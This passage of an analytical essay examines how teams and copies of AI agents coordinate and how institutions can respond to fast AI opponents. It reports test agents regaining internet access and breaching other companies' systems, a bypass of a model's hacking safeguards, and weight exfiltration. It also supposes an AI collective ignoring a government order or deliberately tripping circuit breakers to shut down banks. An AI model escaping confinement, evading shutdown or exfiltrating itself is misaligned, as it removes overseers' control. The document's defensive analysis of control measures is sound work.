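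The team was less clearly faster than a single agent that stopped when it thought it had finished. On most tests, the team took 0.7 to 2.6 times as long as that agent and wrote four to eight times as many tokens. The team also scored 3.6 points higher on average, so it usually gave a better answer rather than an earlier one. The threefold advantage applies when a task needs more thinking than one agent would normally do.

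### The time it takes to get organized

The team was slowest, relative to a single agent, on short tasks. Questions about health took under three minutes, and the team needed three times as long as the single agent because it still had to hire and plan. In another test, both had a fixed time to search for information and then unlimited time to write a report. The team did worse than the single agent with three minutes of searching, and better with five, 10 or 20.

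Zarov and colleagues also compared a single agent with teams on research and engineering problems that lasted up to 12 hours. The single agent led at first. Teams with two or four specialists overtook it after about 24 minutes and stayed ahead, but their final scores were only slightly better, at 19.2 and 19.8 against 18.5. The team with eight specialists scored 18.1, just behind the single agent.

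None of these problems changed while the agents worked on them. If an opponent made the team's plan useless every 20 minutes, and the team had to hire and plan from scratch each time, it would never overtake a single agent. A permanent team would avoid most of this delay, as a battalion does by appointing its officers before a battle. The team would still have to divide the work again whenever the situation changed, and these experiments don't separate the time that takes from the time spent hiring.

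### How the teams arranged themselves

Early in training, the teams looked like the wheel in Leavitt's experiments, with every specialist reporting to the chief executive. Later, the chief executive began to hire leaders for the other specialists. On software projects, lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11% of hires.

Unlike most human managers, each lead engineer built most of the program itself, while the others tested it, reviewed it or added parts. The researchers had expected from economic theory that leads would mainly summarize their subordinates' work for the chief executive. Leads spent 6.5% of their actions on coordination, against 31% for the other specialists. The others read the lead's work 15 times as often as any other colleague's, so the lead did not have to stop and explain. Zarov and colleagues compare this to the "surgical team" that the software engineer Frederick Brooks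 described, in which one person operates and the rest assist. The arrangement also resembles Boyd's main effort, because everyone can see what the lead is doing and work out how to help.

Coordination took 12% of a team's working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. The share rose more slowly than it would have if everyone had talked to everyone. Small teams earned the highest rewards when they spent 5 to 15% of their time coordinating, and large teams when they spent 15 to 20%. Teams that hardly coordinated did worse than average, and so did teams that spent more than 40% of their time on it. But harder problems may need more discussion, so these figures can't prove that too much talk caused the poor results.

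Larger teams wrote more code, but output grew much more slowly than team size. By the researchers' fitted curve, eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as many lines as one. The ratio was about 3.9 on open-ended projects and 1.9 on projects with a fixed specification. These estimates understate the gain from extra specialists because they leave out the chief executive's own work. More lines of code also do not always mean more progress.

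Training made a difference. Avalon-M1 scored higher in the organization of nine than it did alone on 12 of 16 tests, while the two other models that Zarov and colleagues put into the same organization each scored lower on 12. Those models may have done worse only because they were unfamiliar with the message board and the other tools, but the result still suggests that part of the coordination overhead Mieczkowski and colleagues measured comes from inexperience and would shrink with practice.

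Practice did not improve every kind of cooperation. In a stag hunt game, eight agents each chose between a small, certain reward and a larger one that they would get only if at least six chose it. The share choosing the larger reward fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned self-interest no more often than before, but they wrote more about the risk that the others would not join in. Training for a shared reward had not taught them to rely on each other when each had its own reward to lose.

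### What happens in a much larger team

Nine agents are too few to show what would happen to a collective of hundreds. Zarov and colleagues offer a simple model that anyone can extend to larger groups. Suppose that each channel, meaning a pair of agents who keep in touch, takes up a share c of both agents' time. In a group of n agents where everyone talks to everyone, each agent has n − 1 channels. The group's useful output, counted in agents who do nothing but work, is then

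n × (1 − c(n − 1))

In a reporting tree, every agent except the one at the top has one superior, so there are only n − 1 channels in the whole group. Each takes time from two agents, which leaves

n − 2c(n − 1)

If a channel takes 1% of an agent's time, the two formulas give the following results.

| Agents | Useful output if everyone talks to everyone | Useful output in a reporting tree |
|---|---|---|
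| 10 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| 25 | 19.0 | 24.5 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 49.0 |
| 75 | 19.5 | 73.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 98.0 |

The fully connected group produces the most with about 50 agents, when each spends about half its time communicating. Each agent beyond that takes more working time from the others than it adds. At 100 agents almost no time is left for work, and at 101 there is none. If each channel takes a fraction c of an agent's time, the best size is about 1/(2c) and the highest output about 1/(4c), so halving c doubles both.

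Real channels may take up much more than 1% of an agent's time. The tree formula fitted the measured teams best when c was about 16%, which would leave a tree of 100 agents with the output of about 68. The formula for full connection fitted badly at any value of c. The figure of 68 is a rough guess, because the comparison depends on counting use of the shared archive as coordination and no team had more than nine members.

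Managers are also busier than the averages suggest. At 1% per channel, a manager with ten subordinates and one superior spends 11% of its time on them. At 16%, a manager with five subordinates and one superior would spend 97% of its time on them and be as saturated as the person at the center of Shaw's networks. Avalon-M1's lead engineers avoided this because their colleagues read their work instead of asking them questions.

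A tree saves working time but makes messages travel further. With four subordinates for each manager, 100 agents need five levels, so a question from the bottom takes four steps to reach the top and the answer takes four steps back. At 30 seconds a step, the round trip takes four minutes, while two agents in direct contact would need one minute. A military chain of command causes the same kind of delay, but its steps take minutes rather than seconds. Giving each manager ten subordinates cuts the round trip to two minutes but makes the managers busier.

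Messages can also lose information on the way. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) compares trees with stars, in which every agent reports to one center. The amount of text the center can take in at once limits the size of a star. A tree can grow past that limit, but its members have to combine and relay results repeatedly. A tree does better only if combining answers improves them more than relaying damages them.

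Zarov and colleagues put these costs into Amdahl's law. If one agent needs one unit of time for a task, a team needs

T = (1 − p) + p/(n · φ · ρ) + d

Here φ is the share of time that agents spend working rather than coordinating, ρ is the share of that work that is useful rather than duplicated or in conflict, and d is extra delay during which the team gets no work done. Suppose one agent would finish a task in 1 unit of time. Nine agents can divide 80% of the task, but they spend only 70% of their time working, waste a fifth of that work, and lose 0.1 units to delays. Then T is 0.2 + 0.8/5.04 + 0.1, or about 0.46, so the team is 2.2 times as fast as one agent. Without these losses, it would be 3.5 times as fast.

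If d is as large as p, no team of any size can finish faster than a single agent, because the delays take at least as much time as dividing the work could save. If agents can divide only half of a task, this happens when the delays reach half the time one agent would need for the whole task.

The shape of the organization matters less when a large part of the task can't be divided. If 80% of a task can be divided and each channel takes up 1% of an agent's time, a fully connected group of 50 would be 4.3 times as fast as one agent, and a tree of 100 would be 4.8 times as fast. The tree can do almost four times as much useful work, but both groups are close to the fivefold limit set by the 20% that can't be divided. A fully connected group of 100, however, would be no faster than a single agent.

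### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI used a collective far larger than any in these experiments. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 agents directed by the company's mathematicians proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can develop a point where the solution breaks down. The agents ran on a model that OpenAI has not released. Zarov and colleagues add that the roughly 10,000 agents worked at the same time and were the group that produced the final proof.

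The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that work began on 1 September and that by 6 September it had a complete proof, verified by the proof checker Lean. Willison calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. A single agent writing 50 tokens a second would need 190 years to produce that many.

Comparing 190 years with five days does not measure the speedup, because many of the tokens probably went into failed attempts. A single agent might have found the proof after fewer attempts, or never. OpenAI did not run the same problem with one agent or with 100, so nobody knows how much the thousands of additional agents contributed. By Amdahl's law, if 1% of the work had to be done in sequence, 10,000 agents could have been at most 99 times as fast as one.

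The agents cannot all have kept in close touch with one another. If each had spent all five days communicating, it would have had 43 seconds for each of the others. A collective of this size has to work in smaller groups, pass results through intermediaries or use shared records.

A search for a proof also suits a large group unusually well. Agents can try different approaches without waiting for each other, a failed attempt wastes only computing, and only one approach has to succeed. Lean can then check the result, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it. The equations stayed the same for all five days, so the collective never had to abandon its plan in response to an opponent's move.

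## When copies of an AI can act without consulting each other

Copies of one AI model start with something close to the common outlook Boyd wanted officers to have, because their weights (parameters) are identical. Yet Avalon-M1's teams of nine copies spent about 30% of their working time coordinating. Identical weights give copies the same dispositions, but not the same knowledge of the current situation.

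### Shared weights and shared information

Suppose one copy watches a ford while another guards a bridge. If enemy tanks reach the ford, the copy at the bridge can predict what the other copy will do, because it would do the same. But it cannot know that the tanks have arrived until the other copy reports them. The report needs no answer, and it can leave out the plan, the reasons and the request for help, which the copy at the bridge can work out. At the writing speed assumed for Avalon-M1, a 10-token report takes a fifth of a second, while a 1,000-token discussion takes 20 seconds.

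Copies diverge as they work, because each one builds up its own notes and messages. Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently.

### Decisions that need agreement

Designers of databases spread over many machines have worked out which decisions each machine can make alone. Under the CALM theorem, explained in *Keeping CALM* (2019), machines can produce consistent results without coordinating if and only if their program is monotonic, meaning that new information can add to its conclusions but never overturn them. If a hundred agents are searching an archive for a letter, an agent that finds it can announce this at once, because nothing the others find will make the announcement false. But no agent can announce that the letter is missing until it has heard from all the others.

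In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein (2026) describes an election with three voters. Once two ballots for the same candidate have arrived, any machine can announce the winner. If the first two ballots differ, a machine can safely report only that nobody has a majority yet. To make that result final, it would have to close the polls and shut out the third voter. Hellerstein calls this kind of irrevocable choice a commitment, and coordination is necessary only for commitments.

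An AI collective makes a commitment when it picks a main effort, spends the last of a budget or calls off a search. Its members can do much of their reading, drafting and testing without agreeing on anything. Database research offers some support for working this way. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems* (2014) finds that machines can follow many, but not all, of the usual database rules without coordinating, and that this can make them about ten times faster. For example, if an account must never fall below zero, machines can accept deposits separately, but two withdrawals that the account could cover individually may together overdraw it.

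Identical copies can make some commitments without communicating. If they all follow the rule that the lowest-numbered agent leads, and have the same list of members, each can name the leader without asking. But if one copy doesn't know that agent 1 has failed, it will wait for orders from agent 1 while the others follow agent 2.

### The price of agreement

An agent that asks a colleague and waits for the answer loses at least one network round trip. Microsoft measured round-trip times between its data centers in June 2025. If an agent needs 5 milliseconds (ms) for a routine decision and its colleague answers instantly, the decision takes 5 ms plus the round trip.

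| Whom the agent consults | Round trip | Time per decision | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 5 ms | 200 |
| A colleague in a neighboring region | 10 ms | 15 ms | 67 |
| A colleague on the other U.S. coast | 70 ms | 75 ms | 13 |
| A colleague in Japan, from Brazil | 271 ms | 276 ms | 4 |

Today's language models are much slower than this. The fastest one in the video game tests described earlier took 250 ms to respond, so a 70 ms round trip would make its decisions take only about 28% longer.

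Better software cannot remove the delay entirely. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) collects proofs of how long machines must wait when each keeps its own copy of the same data. If every machine must always see the latest change, both reading and writing take longer as the network delay grows. If the machines only have to agree on the order of changes, a read and a write together must take at least as long as a message takes to travel one way, so a designer can make either reads or writes instant, but not both.

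Causal consistency, under which nobody sees an effect before its cause, is the strongest guarantee that never requires waiting. Lee, Bateni and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem*, show what happens without it. Sally posts that her son is missing and later that he is safe, and Joe replies "That's good news". Someone who receives Joe's reply before Sally's second post will think he is glad the boy is missing.

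Lee and colleagues also turn the choice between waiting and being out of date into a formula:

Wait = max(L − C, O)

L is the time an update takes to arrive, including processing and clock errors. C is how out of date an agent allows its information to be, and O is the time it needs to deal with its own earlier events. Suppose O is negligible and an update takes 35 ms to cross the United States one way. An agent that needs current information waits 35 ms, one that tolerates a 20 ms lag waits 15 ms, and one that tolerates 35 ms does not wait at all. The agents need to wait for only one trip, not a round trip, because they have synchronized clocks and send every update without being asked.

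If the connection fails, an agent can either wait for it to return, so as to act only on current information, or keep acting on information that may grow more outdated the longer the outage lasts. A platoon leader whose radio has died has the same two options.

The risk of conflict also grows with the number of agents. Suppose each agent withdraws money from a common account about once a minute, at random moments, and learns of the others' withdrawals 35 ms late. With two agents, about one withdrawal in 1,700 is made by an agent that hasn't yet learned of the other's latest withdrawal. With 100 agents it is one in 18, and with 10,000 it is nearly all of them. These overlaps do harm only when the account is almost empty, and the collective can prevent most of that harm by giving each agent its own share in advance. An agent then needs to ask for more only after it has used up its share.

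### Waiting at high thinking speed

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that fast minds lose more than slow ones when they communicate over long distances, because they could have done more while waiting. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a falling teacup would seem to take hours to reach the floor, according to a passage from the book quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024). A delay of 100 ms, which a person hardly notices, would feel like 100 seconds at 1,000 times human speed.

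How much this slows a collective depends on how often its members consult one another. Let w be the time a person would need for the thinking between two consultations, s the agent's speed relative to that person, and D the delay. The agent's effective speed is then

w / (w/s + D)

The following figures assume that an agent consults a colleague 70 ms away after every ten minutes' worth of human thinking.

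| Thinking speed | Time spent thinking | How long 70 ms feels | Share of time spent waiting | Effective speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 60 s | 0.7 s | 0.1% | 10 times |
| 100 times | 6 s | 7 s | 1% | 99 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.6 s | 70 s | 10% | 900 times |
| 10,000 times | 0.06 s | 12 min | 54% | 4,600 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0006 s | 19 hours | 99% | 8,500 times |

The agent cannot work faster than w/D, about 8,600 times human speed here, however fast it thinks. If it consulted its colleague half as often, the limit would double. At the 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei expects, network delay hardly matters, and agents lose far more time writing messages. A much faster collective would have good reason to keep its members in one building, where network delay is much shorter, and to rely on what the copies can infer about each other without asking.

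### Five copies of one network

In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI built OpenAI Five, a team of AI copies that acted without consulting each other. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each of the team's five characters had its own copy of one neural network with about 159 million parameters, and the copies had separate memories (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). OpenAI (2018) wrote that the copies in an earlier version had no explicit channel for messaging each other.

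The copies of OpenAI Five hardly needed a communication channel, because Dota 2 lets all five players on a team see whatever any of them can see. The copies therefore received nearly identical information. An extra input identified the character each copy controlled, so identical networks could choose different actions. During training, OpenAI gradually shifted each copy's reward from its own results to the team's average, using a setting it called "team spirit".

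In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. The human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but it also won 99% of the remaining games.

The victories do not show how much silent coordination helped. The 2018 version reacted in about 80 ms, faster than people can, and at every step the networks received exact figures that human players have to look up. OpenAI also restricted the game to 17 of its 117 characters. The conditions for playing without messages were also hard to meet, since the copies had trained together for ten months and had almost the same information and fixed roles.

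### Whether copies of a language model choose alike

Language models rarely get that much practice together on the task they are given. To test how well they coordinate without it, researchers use games that players win only if their separate choices fit together. If two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 at random, they have a 1 in 100 chance of matching. People actually match more often because they favor numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

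*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the instructions asked players to coordinate, the models kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to pick central options and people relied on other cues. Models from the same family agreed much more often than unrelated ones. Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then picked the first option in a shuffled list, which would lead copies to different answers if they saw the list in different orders.

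In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model. They scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the outcome game theory predicts when players cannot coordinate. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best outcome in five of seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. Smaller models scored lower, but mostly above 0. In games with four to six agents and three options, most scores fell below 0. The researchers left the two strongest models out of these larger games because of the cost, so we can infer little from them about what a team of frontier models could do.

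*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. She can also signal with a lamp without giving up any points, but the two have never agreed on what the lamp means.

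Gemini 3 Pro always switched the lamp on for a cat, so its copies understood each other. GPT-5.2 gave up points to show the animal about 75% of the time. After the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise switched the lamp on for both animals. Bob learns nothing from a lamp that is always on, and if cats and dogs are equally common, his guess earns 0 points on average. Results from later models are mixed. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 showed the animal more often when they reasoned longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

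*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) says this research found that agents coordinate well with copies of their own model and poorly with other models. That summary fits Gemini but not GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs to play such games, and two programs written separately by the same model often followed incompatible conventions. The wording of the game also mattered. Some models used alphabetical order to decide what the lamp meant, but "cat" comes before "dog" in English and *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

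A short instruction not to rely on arbitrary conventions led the models to choose the safe 5 points every time, and it reduced GPT-5.2's failures in five of nine games. It also made the models too cautious in games where they could have built up a convention as they played. If a collective knows its task in advance, a single message sent beforehand, telling every copy that "on" means a cat, would earn the full 10 points in every round.

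### When copies need to do different things

To divide up work, the copies must make different choices. If ten copies reason identically about which of ten tasks to do, all ten choose the same one. If each chooses at random, they cover 6.5 tasks on average. If each has a different number from one to ten and takes the task with that number, they cover all ten without communicating. OpenAI Five's extra input served the same purpose as these numbers.

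Sinishaw and colleagues found this weakness in games that reward players for choosing differently, where several of the smaller models scored below −0.5. The two frontier models did much better, though the tests do not show how. Numbers solve the problem only while the list of tasks stays the same. If an opponent destroys task 4 and creates two new ones, the copies can renumber the list without consulting each other only if they have all learned of both changes.

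### Shared mistakes

Copies that think alike also make similar mistakes, and even models from different companies do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

High correlation makes a second opinion nearly worthless. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

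n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ρ at 0.2, a thousand forecasters are worth five independent ones. With ρ at 0.77, they are worth 1.3.

Voting has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed with each other more often when they were wrong. Two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

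None of these studies measured copies of one model, which presumably have even more errors in common. In an army, some officers will misread a situation that others read correctly, so part of the force may still respond well, whereas copies could all misread it at once. The collective can check its work by other means, as OpenAI did when it used Lean to verify the Navier-Stokes proof, but few decisions in a conflict allow such a check. It could also mix different models, but it would then lose much of the ability to agree without communicating that copies have.

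### An opponent with the same model

If copies of a model can predict one another, an opponent who has the model can predict them too. Hayler and colleagues put the same game position to each model 100 times and recorded how often it made each choice. Before a conflict, an opponent could do the same with any publicly available model and prepare its responses. The predictions would be less accurate if the copies had instructions or information that the opponent lacked, and an opponent could not test an unreleased model.

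People can also learn a model's habits by playing against it. In 2018, Noam Brown, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *A team of AI algorithms just crushed expert humans* that people might find weaknesses in OpenAI Five's style given enough time. The next year, OpenAI let the public play an improved version for four days, partly to see whether anyone could exploit it. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

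Acting at random would make the copies harder to predict, both for opponents and for each other. Game theorists get around this by giving all the players on one side a common random signal. The copies could receive a secret list of random numbers before they start and use the same entry whenever they face the same choice, which would keep them coordinated while outsiders saw no pattern. They would still need to agree on which choice they were facing, and an opponent who obtained the list from a single copy could predict all of them.

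## How human institutions can withstand a faster opponent

Learning an AI collective's habits helps its opponents only if they can act on what they learn in time. In 2026 the software industry, a government and an AI company each had to respond to something AI had found or done, and their records show how long that took.

### Response times in 2026

Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find flaws in widely used software so that maintainers can fix them before attackers exploit them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a November count of the company's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity adds that total findings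 had grown by 11,813 since 8 September, and fixes by 15. At 15 fixes every 55 days, maintainers would need almost 49 years to fix the flaws already reported to them.

The ledger seems to undercount repairs. A dashboard with the same date lists 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as fixed, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
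| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report, checked or unchecked | 5,087 |
| Maintainers fixed it | 629 |

Anthropic's AI has found possible software flaws about six times as fast as people could check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. Anthropic has also sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers, which moves much of the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the program curl, reviewed 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

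The delay has done little visible damage so far. Garrity traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work and knows of only two that attackers have used.

The U.S. government moved much faster in June. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June, and Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards against hacking. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and spoke to the Treasury Secretary the same day. The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic about a day later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By 10 p.m., less than five hours after receiving the order, the company had taken Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 offline.

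Officials saved time by leaving out steps. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "Is-Informed Letter", which lets the department require one company to get an export license without first writing a general rule. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies did not review the order, and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress the law did not require a review. Officials had also done some of the thinking earlier, since the National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

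Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the danger, and that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. DW reported that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, so correcting or settling the decision took 18 days. The order also depended on the company obeying it, and an AI collective acting on its own might ignore such a letter.

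OpenAI was slower to notice a problem than to act on it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in its security tests regained access to the internet on 8 July and used it to reach other companies' systems. A security alert led the company to discover this 11 days later, on 19 July, and it began stopping the test runs within hours. OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided that the tests could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

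The slow stage was different in the two cases. Maintainers had too few people to check and repair, and OpenAI took longest to understand what it was seeing. Faster decisions alone would not have helped either of them much.

### Deciding in advance

An institution can decide how to respond before an emergency, so that during one it only has to notice and act. Exchanges do this with circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too far too fast.

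In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the main American share indexes fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. The two federal market regulators described the cause in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its selling rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly passed them back and forth. In one stretch of 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster.

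By then the price had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, including 1.7% in the last 15 seconds. The exchange's computers continually checked whether the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders and push the price outside a set range. At 2:45:28 the check showed that this would happen, so the computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The exchange still accepted orders during the pause but did not fill them. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

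In the five seconds of the halt, a program that reacts in a millisecond could have acted 5,000 times, and a person who needs two seconds could have acted twice. Because neither could trade, buyers had time to see that the price was low and place their orders, while the programs could no longer drive up the volume. A pause helps a slow participant catch up if it lasts at least as long as one of that participant's decision cycles. It also has to start without a meeting. If the price had kept falling at the same pace while officials spent one minute on the telephone, it would have lost almost another 7%.

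A single crash is not enough to prove that the pause caused the recovery, since bargain hunters might have started buying anyway. But the price began to recover within moments of the pause, which changed nothing else.

The crash also shows the limits of such a rule, which covered the futures contract but not individual shares. Those went on falling after the contract had recovered. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their level minutes before, some at a penny a share. Many firms had switched off their own trading programs, and their staff needed much longer than five seconds to work out whether the prices were real. A separate rule could halt the whole stock market, but only if the Dow Jones index fell by 10%. The index fell by about 9%, and even a 10% fall would not have triggered a halt, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m.

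The exchanges dealt with the gap by canceling the most extreme trades afterwards, which they could do because trades are reversible. Regulators introduced pauses for single shares that June. A circuit breaker always lets some damage through before it starts, which is acceptable when the damage builds up gradually or can be undone. It is no use against an opponent that can do permanent harm in a single step, such as by publishing a secret.

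People also change their behavior once they know a rule. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, investors rushed to sell before the next halt, and the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, less than a week after it took effect. An AI collective could deliberately trigger a similar rule to shut down a bank or a power company.

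A rule can leave fewer gaps if it lists what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. If a program may contact only ten named computers, blocking all other connections will also stop tricks that nobody had thought of. It will block a good deal of legitimate work too, and someone has to keep the list up to date.

### Defenses that need no reaction

Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, gave a simple test for defenses in *Time Based Security* (1999). A defense works if

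P > D + R

Protection is sufficient when P, the time it holds an attacker up, is longer than D, the time the defender takes to detect the attack, plus R, the time the defender takes to react. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to break into the British government's hardest test network. A company that needed 11 days to notice an attack and a few hours to respond would need protection that lasted more than 17 times as long. The comparison is rough, because the two cases involved different systems and nobody was defending the test network. The previous model needed nearly three times as long as Astra, so P can shrink quickly from one model to the next. D and R depend on how a company organizes its staff.

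Some defenses make P so long that D and R hardly matter. Paper ballots let officials recount an election no matter how fast someone altered the electronic totals. No program can reach an unplugged backup disk or a valve that only a person can turn. An agent that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person gains nothing against a computer with no connection. Like the garrison with standing orders, these defenses do not depend on current information about the situation.

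A faster opponent does have an advantage in looking for ways around fixed defenses. The forts of the Maginot Line, which France built along its border with Germany, mostly held out in 1940, but the main German attack came through the Ardennes, beyond the line's strongest section. A fixed defense does not respond, so an attacker can study it for as long as it likes. The attacker can also target people, for example by persuading an employee to plug in a disconnected backup disk.

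Repairing a software flaw is a defense of this kind too, because nobody has to react to an attack that no longer works. The counts from Project Glasswing therefore measure how quickly institutions can build such defenses. The number of duplicate findings in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. Garrity thinks the number rose because other people find and fix the same flaws while the reports sit in a queue. If he is right, attackers may also be finding them. Institutions have to build fixed defenses before a fast opponent arrives, but they build them slowly.

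### Controlling what stays slow

Even a very fast collective needs chips, electricity and money, and it can get them only as fast as factories, utilities and banks supply them. A large data center takes about two years to build. A regulator who checked on construction once a month, and then needed another month to act, would be six weeks behind on average. By the method used for Blue and Red, that regulator would be up to date about 94% of the time, however fast the agents think.

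Such controls limit a collective's growth but do not take away what it already has. They also weaken as software improves, because the same chips can run more copies each year. A collective that breaks into other people's servers, as OpenAI's test agents did, gets computing power without buying anything.

Shutting down the computers is the more direct method when an AI company controls them. *Entrepreneur* reports that two members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down or throttle their models. A company would have to use the switch before the model's weights are copied elsewhere, because a copy running on other computers would not stop. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) that companies cap how much data can leave the computers that hold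 the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, takes up a terabyte, so the cap determines how long it would take to steal.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Would 11-day detection come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes | No |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | No |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | No |
| 5 megabits a second | 18.5 days | Yes |
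| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | Yes |

At the fastest of these rates, the copy would finish in less than half the time Anthropic took to obey the Commerce Department's order. The cap works without anyone making a decision during the theft, and it works equally well against slow and fast thieves. But agents could look for another way to get the weights out, a stolen disk would bypass the cap, and thieves could shrink the weights by storing them less precisely. Companies could also apply a tight cap more easily to computers that test unreleased models than to ones that answer millions of customers.

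Banks can slow a faster opponent by delaying payments. If a bank holds every payment above $10,000 to a new recipient for a day, its staff have a day to ask questions, even if the request took a millisecond. An agent could avoid the hold by splitting a million dollars into 200 payments of $5,000. A daily limit on the total leaving an account would stop this, but not a scheme that sent one payment from each of 200 accounts.

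### Using AI for defense

Institutions can also use AI to work faster, which helps most at their slowest stage. Some companies in Project Glasswing are repairing software flaws faster as well as finding more of them. According to Anthropic, the security company Palo Alto Networks shipped more than five times as many repairs as usual in one release, and Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster. These companies control their own software and pay people to repair it, whereas volunteers maintain much open-source software. Anthropic sells the AI, so it has an interest in reporting such examples, but they are consistent with the dashboard. AI has helped less where repairs depend on a few people with other jobs.

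Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank only had to recognize the fraud before the money left, so it didn't have to match the attacker's overall speed.

A defender who keeps a person in charge remains slower than an attacker who does not. In the fastest version of the 60-minute cycle, an attacker would complete 16 cycles for each one by a defender who needs a five-minute approval. OpenAI concluded from its incident that it needs safeguards "that operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", and is spending more on programs that monitor its agents' written reasoning. But a monitor built on the same model as the agents it watches may share their blind spots.

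False alarms are the other difficulty. A monitor that checks a million actions a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 raises 100 false alarms a day. If each takes 15 minutes to investigate, they add 25 hours of staff work a day, and tired staff are more likely to dismiss a real alarm. If the monitor can act without staff approval, it will stop 100 harmless actions a day.

### When machines respond to machines

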